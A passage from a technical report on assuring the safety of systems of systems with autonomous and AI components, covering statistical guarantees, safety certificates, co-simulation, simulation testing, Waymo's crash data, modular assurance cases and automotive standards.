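They then widen the intervals, because the detection rate also varies within a band. In their simulated example, the car detects the obstacle in 80 per cent of attempts from 21 metres but only 65 per cent from 29 metres, so a single rate for the band from 20 to 30 metres would be too optimistic at its far end. With the widening, the calculated range contained the true chance of stopping safely at every band width they tried, whereas without it the range did so only for very narrow bands.

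That test favoured the method because the simulated detector followed a logistic curve and the researchers used a logistic curve to decide how much to widen. They also tried the method on a real object detector in a driving simulator and report that the method's estimates remained conservative.

A proof based on images from one airport may not apply at another. Peper and colleagues therefore check the proof's assumptions against data from the new place. They start from a model that, like Cleaveland's, has intervals for the error rates and gives an upper limit on the chance of an accident. They then use the new data to estimate a probability distribution for the error rates there, and calculate how much of it lies within the original intervals. The guarantee weakens gradually as the new surroundings differ more from the old. If the old limit was 1 per cent and there is a 95 per cent chance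 that the old model still applies, the overall chance of an accident is at most about 6 per cent, even if an accident is certain whenever the model does not apply.

Their formal guarantee combines the results for different system states in the most cautious way. In practice they recommend the median across states, because some states have too little data for a reliable figure. The median distinguished well between familiar and changed surroundings in their two case studies, but it can look good even when nearly half of the states no longer fit the model. If those states include the last few metres before an obstacle, the median would be a poor basis for a safety claim.

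The remaining problem is to combine statistical guarantees from several owners. Bensalem and colleagues propose a methodology that includes a formal method for extending such guarantees from components to the whole system. Even without assuming independence, the chance that at least one constituent fails is at most the sum of their individual chances of failure. This bound is crude but already available, and it also applies to the chance that at least one guarantee is mistaken.

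The rule quickly increases the testing each owner must do. If twenty owners each offer a guarantee with 95 per cent confidence, the chances of a mistake add up to 100 per cent, which leaves no confidence in the combined guarantee. For 95 per cent confidence in the whole, each owner needs 99.75 per cent, which raises the 3/*n* rule to about 6/*n*. Each owner must also meet a stricter failure target than the whole service. To show that a service with twenty constituents fails at most once in 1,000 uses, each owner needs about 120,000 trials without a failure, compared with 3,000 for a single system tested against the same target.

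### Certificates that systems exchange when they meet

The two companies in the braking example could compare contracts in advance, but this isn't possible for vehicles that meet by chance, so researchers have designed contracts that software can check. A conditional safety certificate contains several guarantees of different strength, each with the conditions under which it applies. When two systems meet, each system's software compares its conditions with what the other offers and selects the strongest guarantee whose conditions hold.

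The follower's certificate might look like this. The last row is based on the assumptions that the follower's own radar reacts within a second and that no vehicle brakes harder than 9 metres per second squared.

| What the leader's certificate offers | Gap at which the follower guarantees no collision |
|---|---|
| Braking of at most 7 m/s², warning within 0.1 s | 18 m |
| Braking of at most 7 m/s², warning within 0.6 s | 28 m |
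| Nothing | 38 m |

After the supplier's update, the leader would present a certificate with the longer delay, and the follower would drop back to 28 metres. Neither owner would need to contact the other. This works only if the supplier tests the new version and issues a new certificate, because the follower cannot tell an accurate certificate from an outdated one.

In *Computational Intelligence for Safety Assurance of Cooperative Systems of Systems*, Kabir and Papadopoulos object that certificates prepared in advance cover only situations that somebody foresaw, while traffic has no finite list of configurations. They propose that each system carry a digital dependability identity, a machine-readable description of how it can fail, how failures spread through it, and what it needs from other systems. The identity may include conditional certificates along with fault trees or probability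 models. Software agents on each system update its identity from sensor data, exchange information, and work out whether the current combination of systems is safe.

They illustrate this with a production cell in which three robots drill a hole, insert a screw and tighten it. Each robot can do all three jobs but only one at a time. The model uses reports of which tools still work to determine whether the cell can carry on, must reassign the jobs, or must stop. If one robot's drill breaks, for instance, it can swap jobs with another. If two robots can only tighten, no arrangement works. The model gave the right answer in all six hypothetical tests that the paper reports.

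The example is too small to test the main argument. Each robot has eight possible combinations of working tools, so the cell has 8³ = 512 combinations, and the six ways to assign the jobs bring the total to 3,072 cases. An engineer could check all of them before the cell ran. The robots also share one specification, so the example leaves out the difficulty of getting different manufacturers to describe failures in the same terms. The protected property, that a workpiece gets its screw, has more to do with reliability than with safety.

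These studies document no industrial use of either technique. By 2024, industry had not adopted Fraunhofer's certificates, which are of this type. When Kabir and Papadopoulos presented their framework in 2020, the tools for building the models were still under development.

### Contracts at the automated quarry

Volvo and Mälardalen University tried a related idea at the automated quarry. The SUCCESS Project Team wrote safety contracts for matters that were uncertain at design time and linked them to the site's assurance case. During operation, software compares measured values with the limits in the contracts. If the values no longer agree with the limits, the software updates the contracts and the dependent parts of the assurance case.

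The site's geofences show how such a conditional guarantee can work. A hauler can normally rely on its obstacle detector to keep its distance. If the detector is faulty, or the hauler is carrying explosives, the system can draw a wider boundary around the hauler to keep other machines further away. Another rule allows only one machine at the loading point, because a hauler that arrives too fast may not be able to stop even when its collision avoidance is working.

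The team demonstrated its work on Volvo's training simulators, in one normal scenario and two with faults, so the results do not show how the contracts would perform with real delays and dust. One company could also write all the contracts in that setting, whereas automatic updates between independent owners would need a further safeguard. If software relaxes a hauler's guarantee to match its worsening performance, the contract is accurate again, but every machine that relied on the old guarantee has to check its own assumptions before it moves.

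### From prototypes to deployment

None of these projects reports contracts in routine use between independent owners. The quarry project and the TaxiNet studies are the closest to industry. The TaxiNet studies used Boeing's network and data but a simplified model of the aircraft.

Farrell and colleagues reviewed 11 case studies, from mine inspection to hospital triage, for a June 2026 report that grew out of a five-day workshop in 2024 with 30 participants, mostly academic specialists in verification and robotics. They found that most systems described as "real-world" still operate under tight restrictions. The triage system, for example, uses real sensors and advice from real clinicians, but nobody has evaluated it with real patients. The clearest successes are in closed factories and warehouses, where engineers can control the surroundings well enough for their assumptions to hold.

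The report's participants judged that languages for writing contracts between autonomous components, including the uncertainty of learned components, are 10 to 20 years away, and that broad acceptance by regulators is more than 20 years away. Engineers can already write a braking contract like the one above, but they do not yet have a standard form for a promise such as "detects people at dusk, with errors that rarely last longer than two frames", or for the conditions under which another owner may rely on it.

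Better proof tools would close only part of the gap, because a proof cannot show that its assumptions match the physical machine. In one of the case studies, engineers formalised 20 requirements for a robot arm that grasps space debris, proved some properties of its software and monitored others at runtime. Tests on physical hardware then raised doubts about whether the arm met requirements that it had appeared to meet in simulation.

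## Testing the whole in simulation and in service

A contract covers only the interactions its writers thought of, so engineers also run the systems together and watch for interactions the contract missed. They usually start in simulation, where they can repeat a rare event as often as they like and a collision hurts nobody.

### Joining models from several owners

An owner that won't share a system's design may still share a program that simulates the system. Co-simulation connects such programs, each of which calculates the behaviour of one system and exchanges data with the others only at set moments. Kyllingstad (2025), in *Co-simulation errors due to step size changes*, lists the protection of sensitive information among the reasons industry uses the method.

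A common standard, the Functional Mock-up Interface (FMI), defines the functions that each model must offer. *RMQFMU* (2021) describes the basic cycle. For two lorries from different companies, it would go like this:

1. Each company exports a model of its lorry as a program that others can run without seeing the design.
2. A coordinating program loads both models and connects them, so that the leader's speed becomes an input to the follower.
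3. The coordinating program reads each model's outputs and passes them to the model that needs them.
4. It tells both models to advance by one step, such as 0.1 seconds. Each calculates its own lorry's movement without further contact.
5. It repeats the last two steps until the end of the run and records every value.
6. A checking program searches this record, the trace, for violations of a property of the whole, such as "the gap never falls below 2 metres".

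In the Jacobi version of this cycle, all the models advance from the same exchange of data. In the Gauss-Seidel version, they advance one after another, so the later ones use newer data.

### When steps, detail or versions differ

Between exchanges, the simplest way to estimate a model's inputs is to hold them constant. Suppose the leader brakes to a stop from 20 metres per second, and the follower's model calculates the leader's position from the speeds it receives. Each speed is slightly out of date and therefore too high. If the models exchange data every 0.1 seconds, the follower's model places the leader ½ × 20 × 0.1 = 1 metre too far ahead. In the earlier braking contract, the follower's gap was only 0.6 metres longer than necessary, so an error of this size could make the simulation miss a collision.

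Shorter steps reduce the error but take more computing time, so some coordinating programs vary the step during a run. Kyllingstad shows that changing the step can itself leave a lasting error. For example, a car accelerates from rest to 20 metres per second and then brakes to a stop. With a constant step of 0.1 seconds, the car's position in the receiving model falls 1 metre behind during the acceleration and catches up during the braking. If the coordinating program switches to steps of 0.01 seconds just before the braking, the position catches up by only 0.1 metres and stays 0.9 metres too far back.

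Kyllingstad demonstrated this with a weight on a spring and damper. When the weight started from rest, variable steps produced a larger final error than fixed steps, even though they were never longer. With a different starting speed, the variable steps did better. One remedy is to send the rate of change along with each value. Another is to have one model calculate the position and send it to the other, but this makes the models less self-contained. *Co-simulation of Continuous Systems* (2018) adds that accuracy is hard to judge because it depends on the combination of each model's internal steps, the exchange steps and the guesses made between exchanges. Engineers can at least repeat a run with half the step and see whether the verdict changes.

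Differences in detail can cause larger errors. If the leader's model sends its radio warning instantly, while the real lorry takes 0.1 seconds, the simulated follower brakes 2 metres too early. To simulate an AI component, engineers can either run the real network on artificial images, which may not resemble what the camera will see, or replace the network with an error rate. Using an error rate takes less computation, but engineers must then also model the runs of repeated errors that make a network dangerous, or the simulation will omit them.

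A model also has to match the software in service. A simulation with the leader's old model would omit the supplier's half-second check on warnings, so it would pass a pair of lorries that can now collide. A trace is evidence about only the combination of the owners' software versions that produced it.

### Estimating a probability from sampled runs

A single run shows what happens under one set of conditions. Statistical model checking draws the conditions at random for each run, such as the traffic and how long a person takes to react, and counts how often a property holds. The Chernoff-Hoeffding bound gives a number of runs *N* that is enough to put the estimate within ε of the true probability with confidence 1 − δ:

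*N* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Suppose a city wants to estimate the probability that every ambulance arrives within ten minutes, to within one percentage point and with 95 per cent confidence. Then ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, so *N* is 3.689/0.0002, or 18,445 runs. If each run takes a minute, the full set takes almost 13 days on one computer or about three hours on a hundred.

The method needs the same number of runs for ten vehicles as for ten thousand, although each run takes longer. This is its main advantage over exhaustive checking, which becomes impractical as the number of possible states grows. It handles rare events poorly, because halving the margin of error quadruples the number of runs, and a margin of one in a million would take about 1.8 trillion. If no run fails, the 3/*n* rule requires far fewer runs, but it still takes 300,000 to show that a failure is rarer than one in 100,000.

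Unlike road tests, simulated runs can be made independent with a random number generator, but the behaviour of the systems within each run may still be correlated. Suppose each of 100 robotaxis has a 1 per cent chance of asking for help in a given minute. If the model draws each request separately, the chance that more than ten cars ask at once is less than one in 100 million, so 18,445 runs would almost certainly never produce it. The San Francisco blackout caused that kind of surge in one evening, and the simulation can reproduce it only if the model includes a cause that affects all the cars.

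Mignogna, Mangeruca and colleagues (2013), in *SoS contract verification using statistical model checking*, applied the method to systems of systems in DANSE, an EU project. An engineer describes the architecture and adds contracts in an English-like language. A simulator runs the constituents' models, which it can import through FMI. A checker called PLASMA ends each run as soon as the verdict is certain. *Contracts and Behavioral Patterns for SoS* (2013), from the same project, names simple random sampling as its main algorithm.

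The DANSE tools also offer a sequential test, which checks only whether a probability is high enough and stops once the evidence is clear. For example, an engineer might want to distinguish a 95 per cent success rate from one of 90 per cent, with a 5 per cent risk of error either way. The test accepts the higher rate after 55 successes in a row, and each failure adds about 13 to the number of successes required.

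The project limited its tools to performance and non-critical constraints, partly because these need less statistical accuracy. The tools also worked only with a fixed set of constituents, though the project planned to let ambulances join or leave during a run. Mignogna and colleagues describe how the tools fit together but report no case study, so they give no evidence of how many faults the method finds.

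### Searching for a run that fails

Falsification is a search for a single failing run rather than an estimate of a probability. The engineer turns the property into a score, such as the smallest gap during the run minus 2 metres. The score is positive if the property held and negative if it failed. A search program changes the conditions, reruns the simulation and keeps the changes that lower the score. The program needs only the traces from each run, so it can work with models whose owners keep the contents secret.

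A neural network makes the search much harder, because every camera image contains thousands or millions of pixels that the program could change. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) divides the work between two tools, one that searches the behaviour of the whole system and one that analyses the network. The paper demonstrates this method on an automatic emergency braking system that uses a deep neural network for perception.

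A simple case shows why dividing the work helps. A car at 20 metres per second needs 40 metres to stop, and an obstacle may appear anywhere up to 200 metres ahead. Engineers first simulate a perfect detector, and the car hits only obstacles that appear within 40 metres. With a detector that misses everything for the first second, the car hits obstacles that appear within 60 metres. The network's output therefore affects whether the car hits an obstacle only if the obstacle appears between 40 and 60 metres away, a tenth of the range. The second tool can concentrate on images from those distances and vary a few features, such as brightness and the obstacle's colour, instead of individual pixels.

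One failing run is enough to show a fault in the model, though engineers still have to judge whether the conditions could occur in practice. A search that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety, because it may not have tested the conditions that would cause one.

### Language models as scenario writers

In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) used language models to invent difficult tests for a simulated robot. The robot had been trained by reinforcement learning, over 15 million scenarios, to visit numbered tiles in a circular room without hitting obstacles. On a single laptop, one language model wrote four layouts at a time, a second criticised them, the first revised them, and the simulator ran each layout 50 times. If the robot did badly, the first model wrote variations on that layout. Otherwise it tried something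 new.

Hodge and colleagues compared 512 of these layouts with two sets of 512 random ones, running the robot 50 times in each layout, or 25,600 times per set. The robot completed about 80 per cent of the runs in the random layouts. In the language model's layouts, it completed fewer runs and hit more obstacles. Two layouts with a dense cluster of obstacles near the starting point led to 89 and 144 collisions. The researchers identified two weaknesses from the results. The robot could freeze or move back and forth in dense clusters, and it had trouble reversing because its laser sensor did not face backwards.

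The comparison probably overstates the language model's advantage. The model usually chose the maximum of ten obstacles and 20 tiles, and sometimes exceeded the limit on obstacles, while the random layouts varied from a few objects to many. Some of the extra failures may therefore come from crowding, which a random generator could also produce. A third random set, with ten obstacles and 20 tiles every time, would have tested this. Hodge and colleagues also found that the random layouts covered the room more evenly, and they recommend using both methods.

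The experiment involved one robot among stationary objects, though Hodge and colleagues plan to add moving obstacles. In a system of systems, difficult scenarios often depend on timing, as with a power cut during the evening rush, so the scenario generator would have to describe how several systems behave over time.

### The quarry's digital twin

A digital twin is a simulation that engineers match to one particular machine or site and, ideally, update as it changes. One example is the SUCCESS Project Team's simulation of the automated quarry, in which a person can also drive a simulated wheel loader or excavator. Each of its three published scenarios involved two haulers.

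| Scenario | Change to the missions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | None | Both haulers finished, with no collision or deadlock |
| First fault | One hauler received a wrong path | It found an unplanned route and finished late, but could have met people on the way |
| Second fault | The other hauler received a wrong path | The two haulers met head-on and collided |

On a fast path, the hauler had too little time to brake, so collision avoidance did not prevent the accident. The team does not say how many other hazards the twin revealed.

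Three runs are very few for a simulator. The two haulers' missions contain 31 steps in total, and the site has 19 listed paths, so there are more than 500 possible single-step errors. The team tried two of them, but a program could run them all and also vary the haulers' starting times.

The collision also depends on the simulated haulers' speed. The team's table lists path speeds of 20 and 50 metres per second, and the higher figure equals 180 kilometres an hour. The team probably meant kilometres per hour, the unit it uses for the speed limit at the loading zone. If the simulator used the printed unit, the hauler needed about 13 times the braking distance it would need at 50 kilometres an hour, and the result is weak evidence about the real site.

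### Testing during operation

A simulation contains only the systems that somebody has modelled. In a collaborative or virtual system of systems, the full set may exist only in operation, with whichever versions the owners are running that day, so some testing has to take place in service.

The safest form of in-service testing is a shadow test, in which a new component receives live data and records what it would have done, as the guard on NASA's drone did on its first 61 flights. This tests the component's decisions but not how other systems would respond to them. For example, a home-battery controller in shadow mode doesn't affect the price of electricity.

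To see those responses, engineers have to let the component act, which affects people who depend on the service. For example, a robotaxi company might test whether its remote staff could handle a blackout by sending them 240 artificial requests at once. With the illustrative figures used earlier, the staff can clear 80 requests a minute and already receive 60, so the backlog would take 12 minutes to clear. A real car that asked for help at the start would wait three minutes. If the artificial requests were labelled, the staff could put real ones first, but they would also know it was a drill.

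Tests can also affect systems that belong to other owners. If a company stops several cars to practise clearing a junction, a navigation service may record a traffic jam, redirect drivers and later train its model on the data. A fire service may send an engine to a test alarm. Before such a test, the owners need to agree on how to recognise its messages, who can stop it, and how to remove its data afterwards.

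Many companies prefer to start with a small deployment and expand it as they gain confidence. Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues report in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* that experts at a 2024 seminar discussed this as bootstrapping, which builds confidence through the number of miles driven without a crash. The experts also saw a clear need to measure vehicle safety in real time after deployment. But miles can be a poor guide to interactions between vehicles. If a fleet grows from ten cars to 100, it drives ten times as far each day, while the number of pairs of cars that could get in each other's way rises 110-fold, from 45 to 4,950.

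### What Waymo's crash record measures

The largest set of service data on driverless vehicles comes from Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
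| An airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

By this estimate, human drivers covering the same distance would have had 841 more crashes with injuries. The figures include all such crashes, regardless of who was at fault, and Waymo adjusts the human rates for the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

The human injury rate also includes an adjustment for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that people are thought not to report. Without it, the reduction would be about 74 per cent, so the adjustment does not explain the result. The comparison covers only surface streets and provides no evidence about the freeway construction zones that led to California's ban. It also combines all of Waymo's software versions, so a fault in the latest one could take a long time to show.

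An independent study supports the main finding. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the road safety research institute IIHS, covered about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The researchers excluded minor incidents that a person would not normally report to the police, which left 64 driverless Waymo crashes. Waymo's crash rate was 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers, and its rate of crashes with injuries was 81 per cent lower. In San Francisco the overall rate was only 35 per cent lower. The researchers could not calculate rates for other companies because only Waymo published its mileage. IIHS warns that current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

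### Why a rate per vehicle misses disruption

Crash rates measure the safety of individual cars. The human and driverless rates both include crashes in which someone hits a stopped car, but Waymo excludes crashes in which nothing touches its vehicle. If two drivers collide while swerving around a stationary robotaxi, Waymo's figures omit the crash. Police data count human-driven cars the same way, so the comparison is fair, but it leaves out harm that a car causes indirectly through other vehicles.

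Injury rates don't include incidents in which automated vehicles delay others, unless somebody is hurt in a crash. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) lists several such incidents. In one, several robotaxis in Austin pulled over during severe weather in 2024, as their safety response required, and partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. In another, a robotic cart hesitated while crossing a road and delayed firefighters on their way to an emergency.

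A rate also doesn't show whether events happen at the same time. Suppose each of 1,000 robotaxis stops in traffic for five minutes once a day. If the stops are spread evenly over the day, three or four cars are stopped at any moment and few people notice. If they all happen at five o'clock, 1,000 cars block the streets at once, even though the number of stops per mile is the same.

Counting a wider range of incidents helps only partly. Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* includes a CNN report of hundreds of incidents in which robotaxis allegedly ignored emergency road closures, ran red lights or struggled with obstacles. Waymo called them largely isolated. Such a list cannot show how common the problem is without the number of miles driven or a comparable count for human drivers.

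### Measuring the city

One measure of the whole system is the total time people lose. If a robotaxi stops for ten minutes in front of a bus with 40 passengers and 20 cars with one person each, those 60 people lose ten hours in total. The same stop on an empty side street delays no one, although both count as one stoppage. Emergency vehicles need a separate measure, such as the share of ambulances that arrive within ten minutes, because ten minutes lost by a patient can matter more than ten hours shared among commuters. The city should also record its worst hour, since a yearly average would hide a single bad evening.

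Choosing a baseline for these figures is harder. A blackout slows traffic even without robotaxis, so the city needs to simulate how the same evening would have gone if the robotaxis had kept moving. *Predictive Rerouting of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) takes a similar approach by stopping simulated vehicles at junctions and calculating a travel-time index. The index compares each vehicle's time on a street with the time it would need if it drove its assigned route alone. Calculating the index with and without the stopped vehicles would show how much delay they cause.

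That index leaves out streets that were not on a vehicle's original route. Suppose a trip normally uses three streets and takes two minutes on each. A stopped robotaxi blocks the middle one, and the driver detours along two other streets that take four minutes each. The trip now takes 12 minutes instead of six, but the index shows no delay on the two remaining original streets. Measuring each trip from start to finish would include the detour.

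Regulators have begun to collect some of the data. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, companies will have to report system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking, as well as miles travelled. These reports will give a rate of stops per mile, but calculating lost person-hours also requires the place and length of each stop, the positions of buses and the times of emergency calls. The city has the bus and emergency call data. Waymo has the data on the place and length of stops, which it treated as confidential in the dispute over the blackout.

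## Assurance cases, standards and responsibility for the whole

When independent systems are ready to run together, several organisations hold the results of the hazard analyses, tests and simulations. Somebody has to decide whether those results justify running the systems together. Engineers set out the reasoning for that decision in an assurance case, or a safety case if it deals only with safety.

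### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that could be false, such as "the hauler's camera network misses at most one person in 200". The evidence might be a record of 600 encounters without a miss. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Here it applies the 3/*n* rule and assumes that the encounters were independent and typical of the quarry. If every volunteer in the test wore an orange vest, the record is still accurate, but the argument fails because the encounters were not typical.

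In a large assurance case, engineers divide the main claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the main claim for US defence projects should be that the system, within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. Developers also write an assurance plan, which explains how they will build the case and keep it valid in service.

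Kapusta and colleagues want a single assurance case because separate safety and security reviews can each pass a dangerous system. Security testers may check a robot's software for familiar weaknesses without trying images altered to deceive its AI. A safety board may confirm that the robot's mechanical parts are reliable without knowing that such an image could make it move dangerously.

The value of an assurance case depends on the people who judge it. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) reports discussions with stakeholders in the German ExamAI project. Ideally, different auditors would reach the same verdict on the same case, but objective criteria are hard to write, and an auditor needs expertise in both safety and data science.

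Burton and Herd (2023) describe a significant debate over whether anyone can make a convincing safety argument for AI functions such as camera-based obstacle detection. The UK Military Aviation Authority warns in a regulatory notice, *MAA RN 2025 04* (2025), that AI may bring risks that are difficult to quantify in a system's safety case. The authority cannot yet prescribe a solution without "architectural mitigation", which means designing the surrounding system to limit the AI, for instance with a guard.

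### A case with a module from each owner

Independent owners can divide an assurance case into modules. Each module contains the claims that one owner makes to the others, the supporting evidence, and the assumptions the claims depend on. Carmakers already do this with their suppliers. *The DevSafeOps Dilemma* (Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2025), a literature review, reports that ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, recommends modular assurance cases when several companies develop a vehicle's parts.

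Suppose a city wants to show that driverless taxis will not delay fire engines in one district. Two taxi companies operate there, with 40 cars each.

| Who supplies the module | Claim | Evidence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire service | It announces each route two minutes ahead | Dispatch records | The mobile network works |
| Taxi company A | Its cars leave an announced route within two minutes | Simulation and street trials | The next street has room |
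| Taxi company B | Its cars leave an announced route within two minutes | Simulation and street trials | The next street has room |
| Traffic-light office | The lights turn green for the engine | Tests of the controllers | The lights have power |
| **Nobody** | **The interactions between these systems are acceptable** | **None** | **Not stated** |

Suppose the next street has room for 60 cars. Each company's trial succeeds because its own 40 cars fit. When both companies clear the route at once, 80 cars need the space, and 20 stay in the fire engine's way. Both companies ran their trials honestly, but each company's assumption fails because of the other's cars.

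The owners could find this conflict by writing the assumption as a number and comparing modules. They would find it harder to notice that a single power cut could disable the traffic lights, interrupt the mobile network and trigger requests for remote help from many taxis. The claim in the last row therefore needs its own evidence, such as joint simulations, a search for shared parts and suppliers, exercises involving all the owners, and records of what happens in service.

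Combining the modules' failure rates would not be enough to assure the whole system. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) criticise multiplying small failure probabilities, often supplied by the manufacturers, and then ignoring the risk because the result is tiny. In the taxi example, that calculation could give a reassuring figure even though the two companies' cars will block the road whenever both full fleets are there.

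Reusing a module in a new setting is risky too. Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem's good performance in a military tanker was sufficient evidence for using it in the 737 MAX airliner. The airliner's version differed in important ways, which Boeing did not explain to pilots, and fatal accidents followed. Even if the evidence from the tanker was sound, Boeing was wrong to argue that it applied to the airliner.

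The ExamAI project goes further than exchanging modules and proposes that a supplier, a manufacturer and an operator build one end-to-end assurance case together. This suits a supply chain, where each company buys from another and can require evidence in the contract. The taxi companies and the fire service have no such contracts, and the two taxi companies are competitors.

### Gaps in arguments about AI

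Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, compare autonomous AI systems with conventional safety-critical ones. They identify gaps that engineers would have to close to assure both to a comparable level of integrity, and trace these gaps to uncertainty in the assurance arguments. They propose a framework that combines several extensions to conventional safety assurance, but expect it to go only "some way" towards reducing the gaps.

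Simon Burton had already examined this uncertainty with John McDermid. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, a report on automated driving, distinguish between:

- Specification uncertainty, when engineers can't fully describe acceptable behaviour or the conditions the system will meet. People may also disagree, as when a taxi company counts a stopped car as safe and the fire service does not.
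- Technical uncertainty, when a component's performance is hard to predict, as with a neural network.
- Assurance uncertainty, when engineers doubt that the evidence and reasoning support the claim, or that they will continue to do so as the system, its surroundings and public expectations change.

More test images can reduce technical uncertainty, but they do not show whether a stopped car is safe. Burton and McDermid use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend and what engineers specify. The gap widens as machines take over decisions, because a human driver understands many things that nobody has written down. It can also leave responsibility unclear. After an accident, there may be no one who had enough knowledge and control to deserve blame, and the victim may have no clear way to get compensation.

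Burton and McDermid want action at three levels: technology and its users, management and operations, and regulation. The San Francisco blackout involved all three. The cars waited for confirmation, the company had too few remote staff for the surge, and the state did not require the emergency plans that the city later asked for. An assurance case about the cars' software alone would have covered only part of the problem.

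Before deployment, the proposed approach considers how complex the task is, how much risk is tolerable, and whether suitable rules and standards exist. Assurance then continues in service. The approach covers only AI that performs specific tasks in a well-defined context, and excludes systems that can change their own goals from safety-related work in open surroundings.

They also want systems to be resilient, meaning able to absorb events that nobody foresaw. This aim is sensible, but it is hard to show that a system meets it. Engineers can test a fleet's response to a simulated flood or blackout, but these are events they have already foreseen, so the tests show only that the fleet copes with some surprises similar to the ones simulated.

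### Measuring confidence during operation

Most assurance cases are documents that engineers finish before deployment. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) suggests two ways to keep a case current. Engineers can revise the written argument between missions, because it is meant to convince people. During a mission, software can calculate how much confidence one claim deserves and act on the result.

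They tried the calculation on a simulated unmanned aircraft that taxis along a runway. As with TaxiNet, a neural network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from a camera image, and a conventional controller steers. The claim is that the aircraft stays within 2 metres of the centre line. The software checks it as follows:

1. It divides the runway's width into nine bands, seven of which lie within the 2-metre limit.
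2. A set of 280 decision trees, separate from the neural network, estimates from the image how likely the aircraft is to be in each band. A runtime monitor reports unfamiliar images, which make the estimate less certain.
3. A dynamic Bayesian network, a model of how probabilities change from one moment to the next, combines this estimate with the aircraft's earlier positions and the neural network's earlier outputs.
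4. The software adds up the probabilities of the seven inner bands to get its confidence in the claim. It also predicts this confidence about two seconds ahead.
5. If the chance that the aircraft is outside the limit reaches 30 per cent, the software treats the claim as false. It then uses a simple model of the risk of leaving the runway to decide whether the aircraft should continue, slow down or stop.

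The researchers and their industrial partners set the 30 per cent threshold by engineering judgement. It seems high for a safety system, but the limit is some distance from the runway's edge, and a lower threshold would stop the aircraft more often.

The Bayesian model was most useful when the neural network performed badly. In one test, a neural network trained on images from clear mornings and afternoons was used under an overcast sky at 12:15 pm. It recognised only 1 per cent of the positions outside the limit, while the Bayesian model recognised 99 per cent. However, the Bayesian model also rejected 20 per cent of the acceptable positions, while the neural network rejected none. With a different neural network, trained on afternoon images, the Bayesian model made no errors in three morning tests.

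The false alarms could be a serious problem. If the aircraft were within the limit 99 per cent of the time, 10,000 checks under that overcast sky would produce 99 correct alarms and 1,980 false ones. The results also come from a single flight simulator, the same one that supplied the roughly 37,000 images used to build the model, although the test conditions were different. Asaadi and colleagues accept that the model's software would need assurance too.

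In the taxi example, each company could calculate a similar figure for its own claim that its cars will clear a route in time. Neither figure would measure confidence in the last row of the table, because that would require a model of the whole district and live data from every owner, including how much room is left in the next street.

### Changes faster than the case

Many software companies practise DevOps, which joins development and operation in a continuous cycle of small, frequent releases. Nouri and colleagues reviewed 319 studies on using DevOps safely for automated driving and sorted the difficulties into 11 groups, including requirements, testing, certification and tools. They conclude that the safety case may be the hardest part, because almost every other safety activity contributes to it.

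One study in the review reports that updating a safety case for a single bug fix can take up to two weeks. A new feature or a wider operational design domain takes longer. By comparison, the driverless-car company AutoX said its testing tools let it update its software within two days.

The delay matters more when many owners release updates independently. Suppose a system of systems has 20 constituents, each changing four times a year. If it takes two weeks to update the joint case for each of these 80 changes, about three updates are in progress at any time. If the changes arrive at random, the case is fully up to date only about 5 per cent of the time.

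Contracts between the modules can reduce this work. If nine out of ten changes leave their module's contract intact, the joint case needs only eight updates a year and is up to date about 74 per cent of the time. But someone has to check that the contract still holds, and retraining can change a network's behaviour in ways its contract doesn't cover.

Nouri and colleagues found several other remedies in the literature:

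- Developers start the safety case at the beginning of a project and release it in stages.
- They link each requirement to its tests and evidence, so that software can find the parts that a change affects.
- They define safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds that show when a claim in the case may no longer hold.
- A supplier develops a part on assumptions about its future use, and the carmaker checks those assumptions later.
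- Language models draft parts of the case for people to review. In one evaluation, GPT-4 earned an A for its work with a standard notation for safety cases.

The literature contains more proposed solutions than evidence that they work. Nouri and colleagues found no publication that questioned any of the challenges or solutions, but they found few peer-reviewed studies and call for more research into how well the solutions work. They also read the voluntary safety reports of companies developing automated vehicles. The reports concentrate on testing and contain little about requirements or hazard analysis, so outsiders can't see much of the reasoning behind the test results.

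Updates can also cause conflicts between specialisms. Nouri and colleagues note that solutions for functional safety, performance limits and cybersecurity sometimes contradict one another. For example, adding a security check to each radio message could improve the security module but delay a braking warning, making the safety module's timing assumption false.

### What the standards require

Carmakers use three documents from ISO, the international standards body. All three use the same criterion, the absence of unreasonable risk, but each covers a different cause of risk. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a fault in a brake controller. ISO 21448 covers systems that perform inadequately even though nothing has broken, such as a camera blinded by low sun. ISO/PAS 8800 covers errors of an AI system, such as a network that fails to recognise people in wheelchairs.

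Under ISO 26262, engineers follow prescribed processes from design to monitoring in service, and use the results as evidence in a safety case. Under ISO 21448, they set acceptance criteria, look for conditions that reveal the system's weaknesses, and change the design if it misses the criteria. Burton and McDermid point out that the standard does not explain how to set a numerical limit for the risk from undiscovered conditions.

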